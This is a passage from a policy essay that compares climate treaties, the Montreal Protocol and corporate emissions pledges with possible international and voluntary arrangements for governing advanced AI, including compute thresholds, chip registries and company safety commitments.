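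On UNEP's figures, expected warming has fallen by a little over one degree since 2015. The Paris Agreement can be credited with at most that much, and probably far less. UNEP calls the agreement "pivotal". It gave governments a common goal and a deadline for announcing plans, and it gave investors a reason to expect tighter rules. But German subsidies and Chinese factories were already making solar panels much cheaper before 2015, and countries also buy them to save money and import less fuel. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Some of the fall in expected warming also comes from changes in method, which accounted for a third of that year's improvement in the 2025 report.

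Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, and its estimate of warming under current policies is slightly higher than it was in 2021. If renewing targets every five years worked as the designers of the Paris Agreement hoped, the 2025 round should have lowered expected warming a good deal. The agreement may have helped cause the early improvement, but there is little evidence so far that repeated review makes governments more ambitious.

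Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, but by only 0.8 per cent a year over the past decade. In the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5 degrees. To bring warming back to that level by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that current pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

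### The United States leaves twice

The Paris Agreement set no binding targets, partly so that President Obama could join without a Senate vote. This also made it easy for the United States to leave. President Trump took the country out in November 2020, President Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump completed a second withdrawal in January 2026. That month he also ordered the United States to leave the 1992 convention. The Senate had approved that treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without another vote.

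The agreement survived the second American withdrawal, but its expected effect on warming was weakened. UNEP calculated in 2025 that removing the American pledge would add about 0.1 degrees to expected warming. The UN's climate secretariat estimated in October 2026 that the remaining pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that this figure was well below the previous year's because of the American exit.

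UNEP had also raised its projection for American emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes, mainly because of policy reversals. Lower projections for China and several other countries more than offset this increase. China's expected emissions fell because it was building renewable power faster than its electricity demand grew, and it had reasons to do so whatever the United States decided.

### What consensus did in Antalya

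COPs decide by consensus, like the IPCC and the UN cyber talks. In November 2026, COP31 met in Antalya, Turkey, and ended two days late without agreement on its main text, the Antalya Pact. Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) describes this as the first such failure since Copenhagen. The EU, Britain, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands objected to the text, according to Goodfellow (2026), in *The COP We Need #6*, a campaigner's blog.

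Governments still agreed on 36 other items. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists rules for a programme of work on climate finance, guidance on carbon markets and a new board for a fund that helps countries adapt to warming. Most of these decisions keep existing institutions running. Delegates could not agree on the programme for cutting emissions faster, or on guidance about what a national target should contain. The missing guidance matters for pledge and review because reviewers can't easily compare targets that measure different things. Both items return automatically next year.

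There are two accounts of who was to blame for the pact's failure. The EU objected that the text was out of step with climate science and left out the part that fossil fuels play (The Brussels Times, *EU rejects COP31 decision, citing failure to address science and fossil fuels*, 2026). Oil producers led by Saudi Arabia had kept out any mention of fossil fuels. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said afterwards that the Saudi position was "these words must be out" (Goodfellow, *The COP We Need #7*, 2026).

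Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels", and claimed that 130 countries supported this demand, although more than 100 developing countries did not support it. They add that many of those countries would have accepted the pact even though it offered too little on money for poorer countries. The head of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, said the draft endorsed the whole of the 2023 Dubai agreement, which already contains the disputed phrase. Sources in the Turkish presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then objected to passages on trade.

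Much of this comes from unnamed sources with a side to defend, but the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. The EU and its partners rejected the final text, and Saudi Arabia and its allies had largely determined what it left out. Under consensus rules, a country exercises a veto when it keeps words out of a draft just as much as when it refuses the final draft, though only the refusal is public.

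Several governments want to allow votes. The convention's members have never agreed on a voting procedure, according to EconoTimes' *Al Gore Seeks a New Voting Threshold for COP31 Climate Decisions* (2026), and Gore, the former US vice president, called it "literally insane" that one government could stop everyone else. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed an amendment to permit votes. Delegates in Antalya set it aside on the first day, according to Goodfellow's *The COP we need* (2026), and a separate discussion of how the talks make decisions also ended without agreement. On 3 December the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, announced changes, including more advice to host countries and more diplomacy between summits, but these would not end decision-making by consensus, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

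Majority voting would make it easier to adopt a strong text, but it wouldn't make Saudi Arabia pump less oil. A government that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave the treaty, as Canada left Kyoto. Voting would help most with matters that don't need the losing side's cooperation, such as the format of reports or the terms of a fund.

Countries can also act in smaller groups. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed a pledge in Antalya to get 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* (Paul, 2026) puts the current world share at just over 20 per cent. Like the Paris Calls on cyberspace and AI, such a pledge needs only willing signatories and places no duty on anyone else.

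### Observers, cities and fossil-fuel lobbyists

Campaign groups, businesses, trade unions, indigenous peoples, researchers and local governments attend COPs as observers. They cannot vote, so they lobby delegates in the corridors, and they often have to leave when the bargaining becomes difficult. Cities and regions have more influence at home, where many control building rules and public transport. After Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, hundreds of American cities, states and companies promised to keep working towards the Paris goals, and many companies have set their own emissions targets. State AI laws in California and New York now play a similar role, since the federal government has no comparable law.

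Companies can also enter a COP as part of a national delegation, which may give them access to meetings that observers cannot attend. Campaigners object most strongly when fossil-fuel companies do this. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and industry associations in Antalya with a record of obstructing climate policy or lobbying out of line with it, including technology and food companies. Exxon sent 13 people, according to *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026) by Enternasyonal Dayanışma, a Turkish activist site. An analysis by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, cited in Gulati's *COP31* (2026), found that 43 of the 218 business participants in Australia's delegation had links to the fossil-fuel sector, and that 19 per cent of all national delegates did not disclose their relationship to the body that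 nominated them.

Campaigners want the UN to exclude fossil fuel companies from climate talks, much as the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry. Defenders reply that energy companies will have to build much of the replacement for fossil fuels and know what is practical. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because an immediate end to fossil fuel use, unlike an end to smoking, would cause power cuts.

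Attendance figures can't establish whether lobbyists influenced the talks, because they show who had access but not what anyone did with it. In Antalya, oil-exporting governments raised the decisive objections to mentioning fossil fuels, and they would have done so without any lobbyists present. Public pressure seems to affect who attends. Sabido (2026) found in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* that EU governments brought fewer lobbyists than before, though France and Belgium still brought some.

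AI talks could hardly exclude AI companies, which would have to carry out any agreement. But organisers could require delegates to declare their employers and financial interests, as members of the UN's scientific panel on AI should. Such a rule would take little effort, and it is easier to introduce before a dispute starts than after the dispute has lasted thirty years.

### AI has no tonne of carbon

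Pledge and review depends on a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, so anyone can add up national targets and compare the total with a temperature goal. Governments calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel their countries burn, and outsiders can check the result against trade figures and satellite data. Estimates for forests and methane are less reliable, but governments broadly agree on what they are meant to measure.

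AI risk has no such unit. The danger from a model depends on what it can do, who can use it, what safeguards it has and how it behaves when nobody is testing it. A government could not promise to cut AI risk by 20 per cent, because nobody could calculate whether it had done so.

National efforts on AI may also not add up the way emissions cuts do, because for some dangers the least careful country matters more than the average. Suppose that ten countries each emit the same amount of carbon dioxide and nine of them halve their emissions. The total falls by 45 per cent, and everyone benefits. Now suppose that each country has a developer with a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If nine countries block the release of these models and the tenth allows it, anyone who wants such help can still get it.

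Computing power partly substitutes for the missing unit. The number of operations used to train a model is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice and the length of the training run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre holds and how much electricity it uses can therefore tell whether its owner could have trained a model with that many operations.

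Lawmakers already use such thresholds. California's AI safety law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ carries systemic risk. But two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in capability, especially if trained years apart.

### A threshold left alone for five years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a government set a threshold at exactly the amount of computing needed for some dangerous ability, at that rate the threshold would be about six times too high after one year. If the government reviewed it only every five years, as countries review their climate targets, it would be about 7,800 times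 (6⁵) too high by the first review.

A model that once required 10²⁶ operations would then require about 1.3 × 10²². The developer in the earlier example needed 100,000 chips for a month, but five years later 100 of the same chips could do the job in under four days. They would fit in an ordinary office building, where inspectors would have little chance of finding them.

The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement, as the next table shows.

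| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold too high after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| 6-fold | 6 times | 36 times | 7,776 times |
| 10-fold | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant for five years and applies equally to every ability and model size, and neither assumption is certain. Some techniques save more on very large training runs than on small ones, so a small laboratory might not get the full benefit. The calculation also ignores the computing power a model uses after training, when it works on a problem. Extra computing at that stage can make a model more capable, which would make a threshold based on training even less adequate.

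Newer evidence suggests that the problem already exists. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the recent growth in model capabilities came from better algorithms rather than more computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models in the world. Models like these could fall below California's threshold less than a year after the law took effect. Anthropic has an interest in how governments set such limits, but here it drew attention to a gap that could benefit it.

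A government could lower its threshold every few months, or automatically by an agreed percentage. This would keep the threshold in line with the dangerous ability, but it would bring in more developers each year until the rules covered university laboratories and hobbyists. It would be better to use a computing threshold to decide which models officials must test first, and then use the test results to decide which rules apply. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold without a new law, and can also designate a model on other grounds. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year.

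### What states could pledge on AI

Because AI risk has no common unit of measurement, states would have to pledge specific actions. A government might promise that by a certain date every leading developer on its territory will report any loss of control within 72 hours, give a national testing body access to new models before using them internally, and declare any data centre above an agreed size. Other governments could check whether the necessary law existed, whether the testers had received access and, using satellite images and electricity use, whether the list of data centres was complete. Reviews would have to take place at least twice a year. Agreeing on the format of the pledges at the start would also help, since climate negotiators are still arguing about theirs more than ten years after Paris.

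The main advantage of this design is that the United States and China might accept it. Neither would have to submit to the other's rules, and each would learn something about what the other was doing. Paris shows that governments which reject binding targets will often accept such an arrangement, but also that little compels them to comply. A president can join and leave agreements like Paris without the Senate's approval, so an American pledge on AI would be more durable if Congress had put its content into law.

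Technological change helped governments keep their climate pledges, but it would work against pledges on AI. Solar panels and batteries became cheaper, so cutting emissions cost less each year. More efficient training makes a dangerous model cheaper to build each year, which makes it easier to secretly break a promise not to build one. Under the Paris Agreement, governments could start with weak targets and hope to strengthen them, but AI pledges would need to be fairly strict from the beginning.

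Few people have worked out in detail how states could use pledge and review for AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general treaty to which states would add protocols on particular dangers. This design resembles the 1992 climate convention more than the Paris Agreement. Some participants in the 2018 Paris Call suggested that states review one another's conduct, but their proposal concerned cyberattacks.

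The closest existing arrangement is a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in September 2024. Each country that joins must declare whether it will apply the treaty's rules to private companies or deal with their AI by other means. It must also report on its progress within two years and regularly after that. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. However, the treaty is mainly about discrimination, privacy and democracy, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, which could include the most dangerous uses of advanced AI.

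## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The most successful treaty in the climate regime complex is the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. This part of the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, were destroying it. CFCs also trap heat, so getting rid of them slowed global warming too.

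Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. Scientists who advise its members estimated in 2022 that this will avoid 0.5 to 1 degree of warming by mid-century, compared with what would have happened if production had kept growing by about 3 per cent a year. They expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

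*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that 197 states have ratified the protocol and none has withdrawn. Its exit clause is almost the same as the one in the Paris Agreement, which the United States has left twice, so the exit terms can't explain why every state has stayed.

### How the protocol works

The Montreal Protocol became stricter after it was adopted in 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent and the European Community had proposed a freeze, so industrialised countries compromised on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

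Governments could speed up because the protocol lets them tighten the limits on a listed substance without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The new limit binds even countries that voted against it. Members have preferred consensus in practice, but a government that can be outvoted has less power to hold out than one with a veto at a climate summit.

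Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which manufacturers had adopted as replacements for CFCs. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but many trap heat more than a thousand times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Rich countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and most developing countries by 80 per cent by 2045. The same scientists expect these cuts to avoid another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

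Before members set a date for banning a chemical, they take advice from a technical panel whose experts mostly work in or with the industries concerned. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett explains that the panel studies each use separately, such as refrigeration, foam or fire protection, and assesses the alternatives. Companies have a reason to develop substitutes because they know that a proven one will probably lead to a ban on the old chemical. The experts' advice is well informed but not disinterested, since some of their employers may profit from an early ban.

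Rich countries also pay into a fund that covers the extra costs poorer countries face in switching. They had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the protocol. Negotiators had planned to extend the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They dropped the idea because experts found it was not feasible.

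### Why DuPont changed sides

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. DuPont, the world's largest producer, fought the idea, and one of its senior executives told a Senate panel that it was "purely speculative". *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) recounts that Americans more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays anyway, and that the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. European governments resisted controls for longer. The British government was especially close to Imperial Chemical Industries, another large producer, and CFC exports earned the country foreign currency.

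In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze on CFC emissions. The company may have been responding to the science. British researchers had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and a major scientific review in 1986 predicted large losses of ozone if CFC use kept growing. Or its motive may have been commercial, since CFCs were not especially profitable and DuPont expected to do better than its foreign rivals in selling substitutes. European officials suspected that American companies had already secretly developed some substitutes. Sunstein concludes that the reasons for the shift "remain unclear".

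The timing counts against the simplest version of either explanation. In 1986 DuPont still denied that CFCs posed an imminent danger, and it didn't promise to stop making them until March 1988, six months after governments had adopted the protocol. American rules had already closed part of its home market, and more seemed likely, so it had good reason to want the same limits on its competitors. DuPont warned that without broad participation, production would move to countries outside the agreement.

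### Whether there was a dilemma to solve

Sunstein argues that the United States led on ozone and rejected Kyoto for the same reason, its own costs and benefits. He compares the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates for Montreal with economists' estimates for Kyoto:

| Projected effect on the United States | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all members complying | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
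| Montreal's cuts, made by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto, with all members complying | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| Kyoto's cuts, made by the United States alone | About zero | $325 billion |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars. They are also less comparable than they look because they depend on how much value is given to future harm. The agency counted deaths from skin cancer as far ahead as 2165 and gave those distant lives a fairly high value, while estimates of climate damage vary enormously with the value chosen. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs on its own. It therefore had no reason to cheat, and Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a prisoner's dilemma. Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein underestimates how many more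 activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, which would make any climate treaty harder to write whatever the United States stood to gain.

The United States could not have protected the ozone layer for long by acting alone, however. The agency expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the protocol. Other countries had to join, and some had much less reason to, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin and poorer countries wanted cheap refrigerators.

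Barrett's explanation is strongest for these countries. He argues that the fund made joining affordable and the trade ban made staying out expensive, so the agreement enforced itself. Each country that joins makes staying out more expensive for the rest. For illustration, suppose switching to substitutes would cost a country $10 million a year, and its foreign trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth $20 million. If members account for a tenth of that trade, staying out costs the country only $2 million, so it stays out. Once members account for more than half, staying out costs more than joining. If the fund pays $8 million of the cost of switching, the country gains by joining as soon as members account for more than a tenth.

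India followed roughly this path. It had planned to expand CFC production, but signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members offered to help pay for the switch away from CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett notes that members never had to impose the trade ban. The threat was credible because members would have wanted to carry it out to avoid losing business to producers outside the treaty.

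Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperation with those implied by its absence. They concluded that the protocol led to cuts countries would not otherwise have made, while some economists have argued that it only codified cuts that would have happened anyway. American self-interest explains the United States' early leadership well, but it doesn't explain why India gave up a growing industry.

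### The mystery of CFC-11

The protocol faced its most serious known case of cheating in the 2010s, over CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the decline of CFC-11 in the air should have sped up as old foam released the last of it. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent.

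They had to rule out explanations other than new production. They allowed that a change in air circulation could also slow the decline in CFC-11 and might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, and they could reproduce that in their models only with higher emissions. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial gases on winds from eastern Asia. Old buildings were releasing too little CFC-11 to explain the rise, so the remaining explanation was unreported new production.

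The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then looked for the factories. It contacted 25 Chinese foam makers and suppliers through online trading sites. Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) reports that 18 of the 21 that replied admitted using CFC-11. Dialogue Earth's *Ozone depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reports that some manufacturers blamed limited supplies and rising prices of the legal alternative.

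Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island with models of how weather carries pollution. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year than before 2013, mostly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

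China's environment ministry admitted that illegal plants existed but disputed their scale. Sceptics of the emissions estimate told Caixin that 7,000 tonnes of emissions implied about 70,000 tonnes of use, more than China's production quota for the legal alternative. Later research supports the higher figures. By 2019, foam and other products in eastern China may have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013.

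The Chinese government took enforcement action while it was still arguing its case. Its own *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), circulated by UNEP, describes the demolition of several illegal plants, including one behind a seafood-processing workshop. The government inspected 1,172 companies in one campaign and fined six. It also sent inspectors to all 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their earlier level. Emissions of related chemicals began to decline one or two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers may have stopped before the scientists published anything.

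Other countries learned of the cheating, and saw that it had largely ended, without anyone confessing. But the method is slow and imprecise. Scientists took more than five years to publish proof of the rise, and they could trace it to provinces but not to factories. Coverage is also patchy. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, a study of a related gas, found regional estimates based on air measurements for only a few parts of the world.

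### A few producers of chips and models

Only a few companies make the most capable AI models, and the supply of chips is even more concentrated. It depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and finds that most rely on computing thresholds, partly because governments can detect, count and withhold computing power.

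Advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than CFCs, because a small criminal group can make CFC-11 in a village workshop but nobody could hide an advanced chip factory that way. Finished AI models are harder to control, since a single leaked copy can be duplicated for users anywhere in the world.

Having few producers makes a treaty easier to negotiate and police, but it doesn't make the producers want one. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so a limit on their best models would threaten most of their income. They would have more to gain from a treaty if they could sell a substitute for the models it limited.

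### The search for a safe substitute

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to confine the most advanced AI research to one international body, cites the move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. Customers lost little because refrigerators work just as well with a different gas. An AI model's useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers.

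Specialised systems could replace general ones for some work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. LawZero, one of the signatories of the 2026 Paris Call, is trying to build AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. But many customers want agents because agents act for them. If a safer design did the same work at a similar price, its developers might, like DuPont, support rules that their competitors couldn't meet. No such design exists yet for the most capable agents. Substitutes can also cause harm. HFCs warm the climate, and governments didn't agree to limit them until 2016.

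### What could replace the air samples

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from a factory in Shandong even if the owner denies them. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace. Even a data centre that satellites can spot looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a global registry of computing hardware, production quotas for chips and compulsory declarations of data centres. Governments and companies could make false declarations, but inspectors could check them against the registry. If chip factories recorded deliveries of a million chips to a country whose declared data centres held 800,000, inspectors would know that 200,000 were missing without first finding a secret site. This is closer to China's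 checks on carbon tetrachloride than to air sampling, because it tracks an input from a few suppliers. A registry would miss smuggled chips and those sold before it began, and it couldn't show what the declared chips were being used for. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that controls on computing power still need international cooperation and face the usual barriers of sovereignty and verification.

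Late detection would also matter more for AI. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so governments could discover the CFC-11 cheating years late and still avoid a substantial delay in the layer's recovery. A developer could train a dangerous model in a few months and release it before anyone noticed a gap in the registry.

### A trade limit that rivals might accept

Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal for an international organisation to certify states that meet AI safety standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A ban on everything made with uncertified AI would fail for the same reason as the planned ban on goods made with CFCs, because customs officers can't tell which model helped write a piece of software. Chips and paid access to models are easier to control.

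The Montreal Protocol's trade ban had legitimacy because every member had a say in its design and any country could avoid it by joining. China, however, cannot end American restrictions on chip sales by adopting safety rules. A chip restriction modeled on the protocol would require the United States to sell chips to any country that accepted the treaty's limits and inspections, including China. The United States would give up part of its lead, and China would have to trust that a later president would not cut off the supply again.

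The threat of exclusion would also be weaker against China than it was against India in 1992. China has its own AI developers and a large home market, and it is building its own chip industry. As it comes to need less from abroad, it would lose less by staying out. Most other countries depend on foreign chips and models, so a similar bargain could work better for them, particularly with a fund to help poorer members pay for access. Developers would then have fewer places to move to escape the rules, but the two leading countries would still have to settle their own limits.

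## Company pledges on emissions and on AI safety

The climate treaties bind states, but companies have also set their own emissions targets. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, by Lu, Kim and Jiang, reports that 3,904 had done so by the end of 2022. Many promise "net zero" by 2050, meaning they will cut their emissions as far as they can and remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit. Few laws require such targets, so most are voluntary, like most of the safety pledges AI developers have made. Climate pledges are older, and enough of them have reached their deadlines for researchers to see what happened.

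### How a company sets a climate target

A company starts by counting its emissions, which accountants sort into three groups called scopes. Scope 1 covers what its own factories and vehicles emit. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions connected with its business, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products. For a carmaker or an oil company, scope 3 is by far the largest and the hardest to measure.

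The company then picks a base year, a deadline and a type of target. An absolute target limits its total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of output. If an airline cuts its emissions per passenger-kilometre by 20 per cent while its total passenger-kilometres grow by 50 per cent, it meets a 20 per cent intensity target, but its total emissions rise by 20 per cent.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which WWF and three other organisations founded in 2015, checks whether a company's target would cut emissions fast enough to fit the goals of the Paris Agreement. It had approved the targets of 1,859 companies by the end of 2022. A company can also commit to setting a target, and then has two years to submit one for approval. In March 2024 the initiative publicly marked the commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as removed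 because they had missed that deadline.

However, the initiative mainly judges plans, and a company may not carry out an approved plan. The German research group NewClimate Institute argues in *To make progress on climate, we need to hold companies to account* that the present system rewards ambition over action and hardly examines whether companies deliver. It adds that some approved targets rely on loopholes and questionable accounting. In *Transition-specific alignment targets*, the group also warns that a company's scope 3 figures may not be comparable from year to year because its business changes. It suggests adding targets for the particular changes an industry has to make. A carmaker, for example, could promise that electric cars will make up a certain share of its sales, which outsiders could check much more easily than its scope 3 emissions.

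### What became of the 2020 targets

In a study published in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2025, Lu and colleagues looked for the outcome of every emissions target due in 2020 in a sample of 1,041 companies.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Most companies that reported a result had met their targets, but the companies supplied the results themselves, and the pandemic had cut travel and production in 2020. The 320 companies that reported no result are more troubling. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline, whose financial statements for the year did not mention its 2020 target. Finnair had instead set new targets of roughly halving its emissions by 2025 and reaching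 net zero by 2045.

The 88 companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to the failure. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, but only 26 acknowledged that the company had not fully reached its target, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure, whereas the researchers found 12 press releases about successes.

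The press covered only three of the 88 failures, and in each case the company had already admitted the failure in its report. The press did not cover any of the targets that had disappeared.

Missing a target also had no significant effect on a company's share price, trading volume, environmental ratings, tone of press coverage or number of shareholder proposals. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favourably. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target whether or not it met it.

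Lu and colleagues recommend fixed dates for announcing results, as companies have for earnings, and independent monitors who pay particular attention to targets that companies stop mentioning. Both measures would be cheap, but they would help only when a target is clear enough to tell whether it was missed, and many AI safety promises are not that clear.

The type of target seems to matter too. *Managing Carbon Aspirations* (Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer, 2019) compared targets with later emissions in a large sample of companies from many countries. Setting a target had no overall effect, but companies with more ambitious targets, longer time frames and absolute limits did cut their emissions significantly. Companies that already mean to cut emissions may choose stricter targets, so this doesn't prove that a stricter target makes a company try harder. It does suggest that outsiders can learn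 something about a company's intentions from how it words its promise.

### How the banks' alliance fell apart

Banks can influence the emissions of the companies they lend to. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, asked its members to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

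The largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance within weeks of Donald Trump's election in November 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025), some members of Congress had alleged that membership breached competition law. Banks feared lawsuits. Canadian banks followed, and later some of the largest in Europe. The alliance tried to keep the rest by giving them more flexibility in how they set targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but banks continued to leave. In August 2025 its leaders asked the remaining members to vote on whether the alliance should stop having members and only offer guidance. On 3 October it announced that it would close immediately.

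A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest, left. That October, the alliance stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

A bank that left the alliance lost little except some goodwill, and each departure left fewer members to share the legal and political risk. Nearly the reverse happened with the Montreal Protocol, where each new member made it more expensive for other countries to stay out.

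Some banks left the alliance but kept their targets. Wells Fargo dropped its goals, but the other five major American banks still had theirs in early 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The three largest banks in Singapore also kept their plans, as Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reports. Sierra Club, a campaign group, considers the American banks' targets too weak and notes that banks continued to finance new fossil fuel projects while the alliance existed. When the alliance ended in October 2025, outsiders mainly lost a common standard for comparing banks.

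The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could fail in the same way. Its members would share a promise that costs each of them money and that no law would require them to keep. A government that disliked the body could also threaten them with action under competition law.

### What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised to:

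- test their models for dangers before release, with the help of outside experts
- share information on risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws
- help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish their models' abilities and limits
- carry out research on risks to society
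- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

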